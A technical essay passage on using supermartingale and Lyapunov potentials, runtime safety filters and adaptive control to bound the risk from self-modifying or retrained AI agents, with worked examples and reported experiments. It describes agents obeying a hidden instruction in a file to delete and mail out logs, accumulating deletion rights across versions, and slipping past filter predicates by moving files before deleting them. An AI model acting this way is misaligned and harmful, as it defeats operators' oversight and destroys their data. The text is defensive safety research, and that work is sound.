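In June 2013, people on the forum LessWrong argued about whether supermartingales could help with AI systems that rewrite their own code. They were discussing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that introduced a draft paper by him and Herreshoff. Yudkowsky wanted a system to be able to modify itself a billion times without a significant, independent chance of critical failure each time. If each modification carried even an independent one-in-a-million risk, a billion of them would almost certainly cause a critical failure.

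He thought that statistical testing was unsuitable for modifications that could be catastrophic, and that something like mathematical proof might work. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, the risk is still 1% after a billion proofs. The draft's simplest scheme ran into Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that trusts only its proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same proof system. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched results in *Understanding Trust* (2025) for agents that maximise expected utility instead of proving that their actions meet a criterion.

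Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student and the co-author of the finite-time method above, doubted that an AI needed to prove its modifications safe, or that it could. The first tool he would use was a supermartingale, because it correlates failures with one another. A possible step towards failure has to be balanced by possible steps away from it. In the gambler's case, every bet is risky, but the risks do not accumulate, because in 98% of runs he loses his money and never gets near $100. The risk Φ₀/L, like the doubt about the axioms, is present from the start and does not grow with the number of steps.

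Another commenter observed that independent risks need not be fatal if they shrink. For example, chances of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2%. The arithmetic is right, and this is the case of finite total slack. When someone asked what would make the chances fall, the reply was an analogy with the Chinese economy, whose growth had become steadier over time. The analogy doesn't provide a mechanism, and without one there is no reason to expect the millionth modification to be far safer than the first.

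When Wei Dai, another participant, asked Steinhardt which random quantity he had in mind, Benja Fallenstein answered with a hypothetical example. A civilisation controls a fraction X of the universe's resources, and if X ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilisation has a strategy under which the expected value of X never falls. Since X is at most 1, the chance that it is still above 0 at any later time is at least its present value. A civilisation with 98% of the resources therefore has at least a 98% chance of never losing everything. In the notation used here, Φ = 1 − X and L = 1. Because ruin is permanent in this example, Markov's inequality is enough without freezing anything.

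Fallenstein then objected that this seemed "a different description of the problem rather than a solution", because everyone already wanted a positive chance that failure never happens, and the supermartingale condition did not show how to get it. Steinhardt replied that rephrasing a problem can be important, and that one could imagine a potential that combines the risk to humanity with what the AI has yet to learn about the world and human wishes. If the AI were allowed only actions that do not raise this potential on average, it could take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks.

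Fallenstein's objection is correct in that claiming a suitable potential exists amounts to claiming the system is safe. If the chance of ever failing is 2%, that chance is itself a potential that starts at 0.02. The method becomes useful when somebody finds a cruder function whose average change they can check one step at a time, without knowing the true chance of failure. People working on barrier certificates do this regularly for systems whose equations they know. Nobody in the thread produced such a function for a self-modifying AI, and Steinhardt only suggested combining risk and information.

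Steinhardt meant the average to be taken over something like a subjective probability distribution that we have reason to think is well calibrated. But if the potential is simply a consistent reasoner's own estimate of the chance of disaster, that reasoner never expects it to rise on average, however mistaken the reasoner is. The assurance then comes entirely from the calibration, and over a billion steps even tiny calibration errors could use up all the slack.

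A drift condition can now be tested without independent samples. Yudkowsky had asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, and wrote that testing could not provide them unless the cases were independent and drawn from the same distribution, "because otherwise every context shift breaks the guarantee". A reply correctly pointed out that not all statistical tests make this assumption. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that must pass a related test before it adopts each change to itself, with a fixed allowance for errors.

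But the reply does not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about changes of context, since a clean record for one version does not show how the next will behave. Fallenstein made a similar point in a later discussion with Steinhardt, granting that one can verify properties statistically without independent trials but asking how that would help with the distant descendants of today's systems. I think Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had the stronger argument about a billion self-modifications, because the assurance has to come from something that carries over to every successor, such as a proof about the updates or a filter that no successor can change.

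The file agent needs much less. Its developers retrain it every 1,000 steps, so a run of 10,000 steps uses about ten versions. The 3% limit allows a total slack of 0.01, or 0.001 per version. A filter that blocks any action that touches the archive, whatever the policy, could keep the risk within that allowance if the filter is reliable.

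## Potentials that hold for every permitted policy

A filter's rules stay the same when the agent changes, so one way to keep a drift condition valid after retraining is to require it for every action the filter allows. If no permitted action can raise the potential on average, then no policy that chooses among permitted actions can do so, however the agent learned it.

### Switching between safe controllers

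Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built learning agents on this principle. In their main example, the agent chooses once a second which of several ready-made controllers will run a motor, rather than setting the motor's force itself. The designers have checked that each controller lowers the same Lyapunov function, so the agent can learn by almost any method, or choose at random, without losing the guarantee.

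The task was to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright as fast as possible. The motor supplied less than a quarter of the torque needed to hold the pendulum level, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Energy is scaled to be 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright, and the potential is Φ = 2 − energy. The agent chooses between two controllers, one at full strength and one at half. Both push in the direction the pendulum is moving, and push less hard near positions where they would only balance gravity. Perkins and Barto prove that either controller adds at least a fixed amount of energy, Δ, every second. If Φ starts at Φ₀, it therefore reaches 0 within Φ₀/Δ seconds, rounded up, whatever the agent chooses. The motor then switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top. Its energy never exceeds 2, so the agent cannot make it spin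 dangerously fast.

They compared four sets of controllers over 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, with a test after each trial and a time limit of 900 seconds.

| Controllers the agent could choose | First ten tests that reached the goal | Average time in the last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two that add energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Those two, plus constant pushes left or right | 96% | 19.8 s | over the limit |
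| Only constant pushes | 82.4% | 19.5 s | over the limit |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller, with no coasting | 50.4% | 18.7 s | over the limit |

Only the first agent reached the goal every time. The second had the same two good controllers but was free to ignore them, and it sometimes failed. However, the guarantee made the first agent the slowest after long training. The faster agents had learned to push against the pendulum near the end of a swing, which briefly lowers its energy, and the first agent could never do that. Pushing this way turns the pendulum round sooner and leaves more time at high speed, when a push adds the most energy. In a similar test on a simulated robot arm, the constrained agent's final average cost was 320, compared with 284 for an unconstrained agent, but its highest cost in a single test was 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unconstrained agent.

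For systems with random disturbances, Perkins and Barto prove a second theorem, which requires an upper bound on the potential. If the potential has at least a fixed, nonzero chance of falling by Δ on every step, whatever happened before, then the system eventually reaches its goal with probability 1. For example, if the upper bound is 1, Δ is 0.25 and the chance is one half, four falls in a row are enough to reach the goal, and the probability of this in any four steps is at least 1/16. The system then has at most a 0.16% chance of not reaching the goal within 400 steps. Perkins and Barto call the upper bound unusual in the literature and leave a version based on supermartingales to future work. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that their examples assume the designers know the equations of motion. In that case, the agent could learn in simulation, where mistakes do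 no harm.

### Common Lyapunov functions

A *switched system* can jump between several rules of motion. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, defines a *common Lyapunov function* as one that decreases under every rule, at a rate that does not depend on which rule is active. Such a function keeps decreasing however often the system switches. An agent being retrained is also a switched system, where each version of the agent is one rule.

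Rules that are each safe alone can be unsafe in combination. Suppose a system consists of two numbers, (x, y). Rule A replaces them with (2y, 0), and rule B replaces them with (0, 2x). Either rule, applied twice in a row, brings both numbers to 0. But if the system starts at (0, 1) and the rules alternate, starting with A, it goes to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps growing without limit.

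The file agent could fail in the same way. Suppose one version requests deletion rights but never deletes anything, while the next deletes whatever it can but never requests rights. If the agent starts without rights, either version alone is harmless. But updating from the first to the second is disastrous, because the second inherits the rights the first collected. The developers could give each version its own potential, but they would then have to account for the jump in the potential's value at the update.

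If a switched system settles down uniformly under every sequence of switches, a common Lyapunov function always exists. However, Liberzon says there is no systematic procedure for constructing one in general. Even for linear systems, quadratic functions do not always suffice. *On Path-Complete Lyapunov Functions* (2017) notes that whether a linear system is stable under arbitrary switching is in general undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case.

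### The worst-case potential

For limits on the chance of harm, we can at least write down the best potential that holds for every permitted policy. For each state x, let Φ*(x) be the highest probability, under any permitted policy, of ever reaching an unsafe state from x. Φ* lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 in every unsafe state.

To see that it never rises on average, suppose the agent takes some permitted action a in a safe state x and the most dangerous permitted policy takes over from the next state, x′. The overall chance of harm is the average of Φ*(x′). But "take action a, then follow the most dangerous policy" is itself a permitted policy, so its chance of harm cannot exceed the highest possible one:

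E[Φ*(x′) | x, a] ≤ Φ*(x) for every permitted action a.

A policy that chooses at random among permitted actions only averages these inequalities, so Φ* is a supermartingale under every permitted policy, at least until the first failure. Retraining the agent at any time does not affect this. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from the starting state x₀ is at most Φ*(x₀). No other potential that is valid for every permitted policy can give a smaller bound, because permitted policies can bring this chance arbitrarily close to Φ*(x₀).

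For a task of limited length, one can calculate the potential backwards from the end. Let Φ*(x, k) be the highest chance of harm when k steps remain. With no steps left, it is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, its value in a safe state is

Φ*(x, k) = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of E[Φ*(x′, k − 1) | x, a].

Suppose the file agent's filter tries to block deletions of the company archive but misses one attempt in 10,000 at random. The most dangerous permitted policy attempts a deletion on every step, so the potential starts at about 1% for a task of 100 steps and 63% for one of 10,000 steps. Without a time limit, it is 1. If the filter also locks the agent out after three attempts, the potential starts at about 0.0003 however long the agent runs. The state must then include the number of attempts so far, because this affects what the filter allows. If the filter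 always misses one way of naming the archive's folder, the potential is 1 wherever the agent could use that name, even if no version of the agent has ever tried it.

Without a filter, the most dangerous policy would be to keep requesting deletion rights until they are granted and then delete the archive. If such requests eventually succeed, Φ* is 1 in every state from which the agent can make them. Φ* still satisfies the drift condition, but it gives no safety guarantee in those states. The usefulness of the worst-case potential therefore depends on how well the filter restricts the agent's policies.

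### The price of assuming the worst

A filter that guards against every permitted policy will sometimes obstruct a policy that was safe enough. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this is unavoidable for ordinary filters when the company tolerates some risk. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two folders, in each of which it can either work safely or destroy something for certain, and the company tolerates a 50% risk. A policy that is destructive in only one folder is acceptable, but a policy that is destructive in both is not. If the filter blocks destruction in the first folder, it obstructs an acceptable policy. If it allows destruction there, it must block it in the second folder, which obstructs another acceptable policy. The problem arises because the filter's decision can depend only on what the agent does in the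 folder it reached, not on what it would have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues also test a pessimistic filter, which assumes the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on every path it did not take. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a traditional filter that permits only the safest actions. If the company tolerates no risk, the conflict disappears, and a filter can be safe while allowing every safe policy.

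*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by having the agent declare, with every action, the *violation budget* it will have in each possible next state. This budget is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much risk the agent may still take. The filter accepts the choice only if the average next budget, under the least favourable probabilities, is no higher than the present one. In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with 0.5 and can claim a budget of 1 in the first folder and 0 in the second. This settles in advance that the filter will allow the destructive action only in the first folder.

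The violation budget is a bounded potential that never rises on average under any permitted policy. The paper proves that every policy that passes the filter is safe. Under further assumptions, and if the lowest achievable risk is calculated exactly, an agent behind the filter can also earn as much reward as the best safe policy. But the agent must be able to make such declarations, and in the experiments a heuristic chose them.

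The paper's experiments also show the danger of trusting estimated probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled each action up to 20,000 times in simulators of three small environments, including a version of Pacman. Filters that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Filters that allowed for sampling error stayed within the limit but got lower rewards until more data came in.

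### A worst-case potential from ordinary logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how to calculate a worst-case potential from logs of an agent's normal work. A company has these logs, but it cannot repeat a destructive action, such as deleting its archive, thousands of times to learn its effects.

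Engineers first choose a few *predicates*, true-or-false statements such as "the agent can write to files" or "the agent is in a protected directory". Their values make up the state, which replaces the transcript of what the agent has read and done. The actions are a few types of tool call, plus a halt action that hands control to a person and ends the task safely. The engineers also list the states that each action could lead to. Listing impossible states does no harm, but the guarantee fails if the list omits a possible one.

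The method then estimates the probabilities from the logs. For each pair of state and action, it uses exactly the first n recorded outcomes, with n chosen before the engineers look at the logs. Fixing n in advance matters because the number of records can depend on the outcomes. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after it fails. If a pair has fewer than n records, the method treats its probabilities as completely unknown.

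The true probabilities will differ somewhat from the recorded frequencies, so the method surrounds the frequencies with a *confidence set* of probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. If one adds up the differences between the true and recorded values over all m possible outcomes, the total should be no more than

r = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)),

where R is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes and δ is the accepted chance that the logs mislead for at least one of them. With two possible outcomes, 100 pairs, 10,000 records for each and a δ of 5%, r is about 0.041. At most half of this, about 0.02, can move from the better outcome to the worse one. An outcome that occurred in 1% of the records could therefore have a probability of up to 3%, and one that never occurred could have a probability of 2%.

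The next stage is *robust value iteration*. This is the backward calculation described above, except that every step uses both the most dangerous permitted action and the most dangerous probabilities in the confidence set. If the true probabilities lie within their sets, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting potential is at least as high as the true worst-case potential and is a supermartingale under every permitted policy as the remaining steps run down. Its starting value is therefore an upper bound on the chance of harm during the task, whichever model the company puts behind the filter.

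An algorithm can use the same calculation to design the filter. It starts by allowing every action, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the limit is low enough. It prioritizes removals that reduce the risk a lot and that a competent agent would rarely miss. A filter that allows only halting has a limit of 0, so the algorithm always finds an answer, but the resulting filter may not be useful.

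### The grid and the file sandbox

Baheri and Wei first tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid whose true probabilities they knew. The agent had 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one without entering a forbidden central block of nine cells, and its moves slipped with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the most dangerous policy entered the block almost every time. The method built a filter from 12,000 logged episodes and certified a risk of at most 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, so the certified bound was valid but eight times the actual value. They repeated the procedure on 100 independent sets of logs, and the true risk was below the certified bound every time.

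Much of the gap comes from limited data. For the same filter, the certificate fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The rule of using only the first n records also made the filter stricter, so it forbade 50.5% of all state–action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used every record.

The second test was closer to the file agent. In a simulated file system, an agent had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a protected directory. It could cause harm by two routes: giving itself write access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took either route, yet the resulting filter blocked both. The filter forbade only 4.2% of the 96 state–action pairs, and the certified risk rounded to 0.00.

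A filter that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities also certified zero risk, but it forbade nothing because the logs contained no harm. An adversarial agent using this filter caused harm every time. A cruder rule that forbade any pair with fewer than ten records was safe but forbade 80.2% of the pairs. The robust method did better because, for an unfamiliar action, it assumes the worst outcome among those the engineers listed, so it can still allow the action if none of them leads to harm.

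Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the filter without adjusting it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are. Each controller ran for 150 episodes. In 39 of these, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out. The paper gives detailed results for five of the seven controllers.

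| Controller | Unsafe episodes without the filter | Successful without the filter | Successful with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

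With the filter, none of the seven controllers caused an unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. At 95% confidence, each controller's unsafe rate could still be as high as about 2%. At temperature 0, the largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 episodes without the filter. The filter blocked the deletion in all 39 without reducing the model's success rate.

The 3-billion-parameter model did much better with the filter. It tended to give itself write access too early, and when the filter blocked this and required another choice, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A filter that ended the task at the first forbidden call would have prevented that recovery. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two other designs, one that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and one that offers the agent only safe actions.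 The smallest model opened every episode at temperature 0 with a forbidden call and never finished the task, because a filter can't give an agent the ability to do the task.

These results are good evidence that one filter can work with several models. They are weaker evidence that it would work in a real company, because Baheri and Wei designed both the sandbox and the predicates, and the predicates covered every route to harm. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. The mathematics also applies to stronger models, but a stronger model is more likely to find a route to harm that the predicates do not describe.

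### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee relies on the *Markov assumption* that, given the present state and action, the rest of the history does not affect what happens next. Suppose the file agent moves the archive to an ordinary folder and deletes it 50 steps later. If the only relevant predicate is whether the agent is in a protected directory, the filter will treat this as a routine deletion. The engineers would need another predicate that records where files came from. Training could make the problem worse, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to use such gaps.

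Predicates can also be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) distinguishes properties that a program can check exactly from those that only a fallible judge can assess, such as whether a message contains personal information. A program can check whether a file is in a certain folder, but deciding whether a user's message authorises deleting the file may require interpretation.

Baheri and Wei calculate how much a limited violation of the Markov assumption raises the limit on risk. If the outcome probabilities for the same state and action vary with the earlier history by at most η, measured in the same way as r, the limit rises by at most Tη/2 over a task of T steps. This corresponds to a slack of η/2 per step in the drift condition.

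For the sandbox, Baheri and Wei's statistical test found no significant dependence on the previous state. The largest difference they measured was 0.08, well within the 0.20 that chance could produce, so the true dependence may well be zero. But a dependence of 0.08 would add 10 × 0.08/2 = 0.4 to the limit over a task of ten steps, eight times the risk budget of 0.05. To limit the addition to 0.01, η would have to be at most 0.002 for ten steps and 0.000002 for 10,000 steps. The test can catch serious mistakes, since it found dependence in four of the seven pairs it could check when they removed the predicate for confirmation. As they stress, however, it can refute a set of predicates but cannot prove it adequate, and it cannot check pairs that the logs do not contain.

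The certificate also depends on the environment responding to an action in the same way whoever takes it. This is reasonable for a file system, which carries out a deletion command whichever model issued it, but people may respond differently to different agents. Suppose the logs show that administrators grant 10% of requests for deletion rights, but a retrained version of the agent writes more persuasive requests and has 30% of them granted. The confidence set no longer contains the true probability, so the certificate no longer holds. The engineers could treat the administrators' answers as completely unknown and calculate the certificate as if every request were granted. It would then still hold after the change, but the filter would probably have to be much stricter about requests or about what the agent can do with the rights. A drift monitor is useful even though the certificate is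 meant to cover every policy, because a potential that rises on average despite the filter is a sign that one of the assumptions has failed.

The certificate also covers only one task of limited length. A company whose agent carries out 1,000 tasks, each with a certified risk of 5%, could expect up to 50 unsafe outcomes. To keep the total risk over those tasks below 3%, it would need a limit of 0.003% per task. It must also ensure each task begins in a state the certificate covers, for example by withdrawing any rights left over from the previous task.

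Logs alone can hardly establish such a low figure. Suppose each task involves one action that could destroy the archive but has never done so. With the formula for r and the same 100 pairs, the company would need about 4.6 billion records of that action to certify a risk of 0.00003. The sandbox filter achieved its limit of 0.00 by blocking the calls that open the two harmful routes. To protect the archive for years, the company would likewise have to put it where no permitted action can reach it.

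## Potentials that include the learner's parameters

The worst-case potential doesn't depend on how an agent learns, because it has to hold whatever the agent does. *Adaptive control*, the engineering of controllers that adjust themselves while they run, instead includes the learner's parameters in the potential. The system may then move further from its target for a while, as long as the learner's parameters improve enough to compensate.

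Engineers began including the learner's parameters in the potential after a simpler approach failed. The *MIT rule* of 1958 adjusted each parameter in whichever direction reduced the current error. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, this could make a system unstable, especially when adjustments lagged behind measurements. In the 1960s, several researchers began to derive their learning rules from Lyapunov functions instead. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that, in hindsight, the MIT rule used only part of a Lyapunov function, because it included the performance error but not the parameter error.

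### One unknown number

Let x be the tilt of a balancing robot in degrees, and let x' now stand for the rate at which x changes, not for the next state. Suppose that

x' = ax + u,

where u is the push from the motor and a is a number that the designers do not know. If a is 2 and the motor does nothing, the tilt grows more than sevenfold every second. The controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt, with u = −kx, so x' = (a − k)x and the robot rights itself if the *gain* k is greater than a. Since the designers don't know a, they let the gain rise whenever the robot is not upright:

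k' = gx²,

where g sets the speed of learning. For the proof, choose a gain that would work, k* = a + 1, and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

This potential is called V here because, unlike Φ, it has no fixed ceiling. Its first term measures the physical error and changes at the rate (a − k)x². The second measures the parameter error and changes at the rate (k − k*)k'/g = (k − a − 1)x². The two rates sum to −x², so V falls at rate x² for any a. While the gain k is below a, the first term grows, but the second falls faster.

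V can never drop below 0, so by a continuous version of the telescoping argument, the total squared error over the whole run is at most the starting value of V. The tilt is also limited at every moment, because x²/2 cannot exceed V.

Suppose a = 2, g = 1, and the robot starts with a tilt of 1 and a gain of 0. V starts at 1/2 + 9/2 = 5, so the total squared error is at most 5 and the tilt never exceeds √10, or about 3.2 degrees. In this simple case, the equations also have an exact solution.

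| Moment | Tilt | Gain | Physical part of V | Parameter part of V | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Greatest tilt | 2.24 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Long run | 0 | 4.24 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The tilt more than doubles before it shrinks, so a potential based on tilt alone would rise at first. The total squared error is 4.24, below the limit of 5.

The gain settles at 4.24, not at k* = 3. The controller learns enough to balance the robot without learning the value of a. Making the parameters converge to their true values usually requires *persistent excitation*, meaning inputs that vary enough to reveal every unknown parameter.

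Annaswamy and Fradkov give a version of the proof for systems with many variables. It requires that some fixed setting of the controller would produce the desired behaviour, and that the designers know in which direction the control acts. The second requirement would fail if somebody wired the robot's motor backwards. The learning rule would then keep raising the gain and increasing the tilt, which in the equations would reach infinity in less than 0.8 seconds.

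The guarantee also depends heavily on the starting point. If a were 20, V would start at 221 and the tilt would reach 20 degrees before the controller brought it down. A long calm period does not rule out a large tilt later. If a jumped from 2 to 10 after the robot had settled, perhaps because somebody put a load on it, V would jump from 0.76 to about 23, and the slightest nudge would lead to a tilt of nearly 6 degrees. V limits the damage only from a point at which its value is known, whereas a bounded potential would limit it from any point in the run.

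### When the model leaves something out

The learning rule never lowers the gain. If a steady breeze adds a constant d to x', the robot comes to rest with a tilt of d/(k − a). Because this tilt is never exactly zero, the gain rises forever. This is harmless in the idealised equations, since a higher gain only brings the robot closer to upright.

A real motor, however, does not respond instantly. Suppose each command passes through two stages that each lag by 0.1 seconds. A standard stability test then shows that only gains between 2 and 12.8 keep the robot upright. With d = 1, the gain drifts from 4.24 to 12.8 in about seven minutes, and the robot then begins to swing out of control. With d = 0.1, this takes about eleven and a half hours.

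Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, demonstrated this kind of failure in the leading algorithms of the time. In their main simulations, the controller was designed for a system with one mode of response, but the simulated system also had two faster modes. The controller had to hold the output constant while a small oscillating disturbance affected the measurements. When the disturbance had a frequency of 16.1 radians per second (about 2.5 cycles per second), the controller's corrections arrived half a cycle late, so they reinforced the error and the system became unstable.

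At half that frequency, the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but one of the parameters kept drifting until control failed. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused control to fail. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that a persistent disturbance of any size would destabilise such a system, in a time inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. The published proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed that designers knew the structure of the system and had only to learn its parameters, which is rarely true of physical machines.

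A monitor that checked only the output would miss this drift until it was nearly too late. It could not track V directly, because V depends on the unknown a. But if the designers know that a is between −4 and 2, then V starts at no more than 5, and a total squared error above 5 would prove that one of their assumptions was false. The gain equals that total here, so the monitor only has to check whether the gain has passed 5. If the breeze with d = 1 begins after the robot has settled, the alarm sounds in about five seconds, almost seven minutes before the robot becomes unstable. However, any lasting disturbance eventually sets off the alarm, even if the robot's motor is so fast that the drift does no harm.

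### The X-15 accident

People often cite the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which killed Major Michael Adams, as a warning about adaptive control. That plane was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This practical rule was not derived from a Lyapunov function, so the accident did not refute a stability proof. The controller flew 65 times, the last being the fatal flight, and handled re-entry better than the fixed controllers on the other two aircraft.

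Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what happened in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment on the wing began disturbing the aircraft's systems and continued for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin but came out in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

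Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the forces from the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They also fault managers for not requiring tests of the experimental equipment, and ground control, which could probably have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of trouble. The oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation named vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres.

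On two earlier flights, the controller had briefly lost control of the aircraft's roll. NASA explains that the pilot's commands saturated the electronics, which hid the small oscillations that the gain changer used as a warning sign. The gain then rose when it should have fallen.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the accident and replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on modern stability theory. The new controller recovered from the simulated failure, and they claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it. I think this claim is too strong. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin, so the new controller might not have coped with the real failure.

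### Repairs and their costs

After these failures, engineers modified the learning rules so that disturbances could not push the parameters too far. Three common modifications are easy to try on the balancing robot.

A *dead zone* switches learning off when the error is small. Suppose the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 and the gain changes only while the tilt is above 0.2 degrees. Above that tilt, V falls by at least 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02 per second. V starts at 5, so the robot spends at most 250 seconds in total outside the dead zone, and the gain never exceeds 6.2. The designers have to accept a permanent tilt of up to 0.2 degrees. They must also know the maximum size of the disturbance in advance, since a larger one than they assumed could start the drift again.

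*Projection* keeps the parameters within a range the designers choose. If the gain can't go above 10, it can't drift to 12.8. The proof still works if k* is inside the range, because stopping the gain at the edge never moves it away from k*. Projection also bounds the parameter part of V, though not the physical part. But if the range is 0 to 10 and a turns out to be 11, no permitted gain can balance the robot. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a smooth form of projection to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics from any starting point, for linear systems in which every state variable can be measured.

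*Leakage* pulls the parameters back towards a default value, much as weight decay does in machine learning. For the robot, the rule becomes k' = gx² − sk, where s is the rate of leakage. The designers no longer need to know how large the disturbance is, but the controller slowly loses what it has learned. With s = 0.01 and no disturbance, the gain falls below 2 after a little over a minute of calm, and the robot is again unstable. Nearly three minutes into the run, the tilt suddenly grows beyond its starting value before the controller relearns the gain. Such bursts eventually die down, but the robot is left with a tilt of about 0.14 degrees.

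With such modifications, designers usually accept errors that do not vanish but stay bounded in proportion to the disturbances. Annaswamy and Fradkov mention another option, which is to keep the original learning rule and make the command signals persistently exciting. This helps the controller identify its parameters, but the machine then has to keep moving in ways its task may not require.

### From one gain to a neural network

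The proof for the robot requires that a suitable target gain exists, but not that anyone knows its value. A suitable target is much harder to find for a large neural network. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the output. A network could therefore behave perfectly while its weights were far from the chosen target. It could also move closer to the target and behave worse, since a small change to some weights may affect behaviour more than a large change to others.

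The cancellation in the robot's proof is exact because the gain enters the equation of motion linearly. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes how researchers extend the method to deep networks by approximating the network as linear around its current weights. The leftover error grows roughly with the square of the distance to the ideal weights, so it is small near them but may outweigh the other terms in the proof farther away. The paper also notes that symmetries among the weights can interfere with the condition that makes the weight error shrink.

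A second obstacle is that developers rarely design the learning rule and the potential together. The robot's designers chose k' = gx² so that the unknown terms would cancel, but the file agent's developers chose their training method to please users. Nothing in that method ensures that when the risk of deletion rises, some other part of a potential falls. Annaswamy and Fradkov say the stability of controllers based on reinforcement learning is difficult to prove, partly because the controllers' objective is an average over random disturbances. Developers must estimate this average from samples, which can leave the stability conditions unverified or violated.

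The file agent also has no equivalent of the robot's tilt sensor. Its learning rule would need an accurate measure of how far each action was from the right one. Users' reactions are a poor substitute, since a user may be pleased with a deletion that later turns out to be disastrous.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to neural networks that control machines. In *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025), the potential adds up the robot's tracking errors and the errors in the weights of every layer. The proof assumes ideal weights exist, up to some approximation error. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) derives its weight updates from a Lyapunov analysis and adds random exploration that fades as the controller learns. It guarantees, with a certain probability, that the errors eventually stay within a limited range, but not that they go to zero. *Lyapunov-based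 Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a controller.

Other designs apply the Lyapunov-style rule to only part of the network. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adapts one chosen layer to recover from faults, and again shows that the errors end up within a limited range. In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the rule updates only the output layer in real time, while a conventional algorithm trains the inner layers in parallel. With the inner layers held fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights that the rule adjusts, as it did in the robot. Those weights converge only if the recorded data is varied enough.

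The method can work for these controllers because their error is measurable and their learning rule was designed for the proof. To use it for the file agent, the developers would first need a reliable measure of error, and would then have to replace their training method with one derived from a potential. If they want to keep their training method, they can instead test each update before adopting it.

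## Accepting only updates that keep the potential valid

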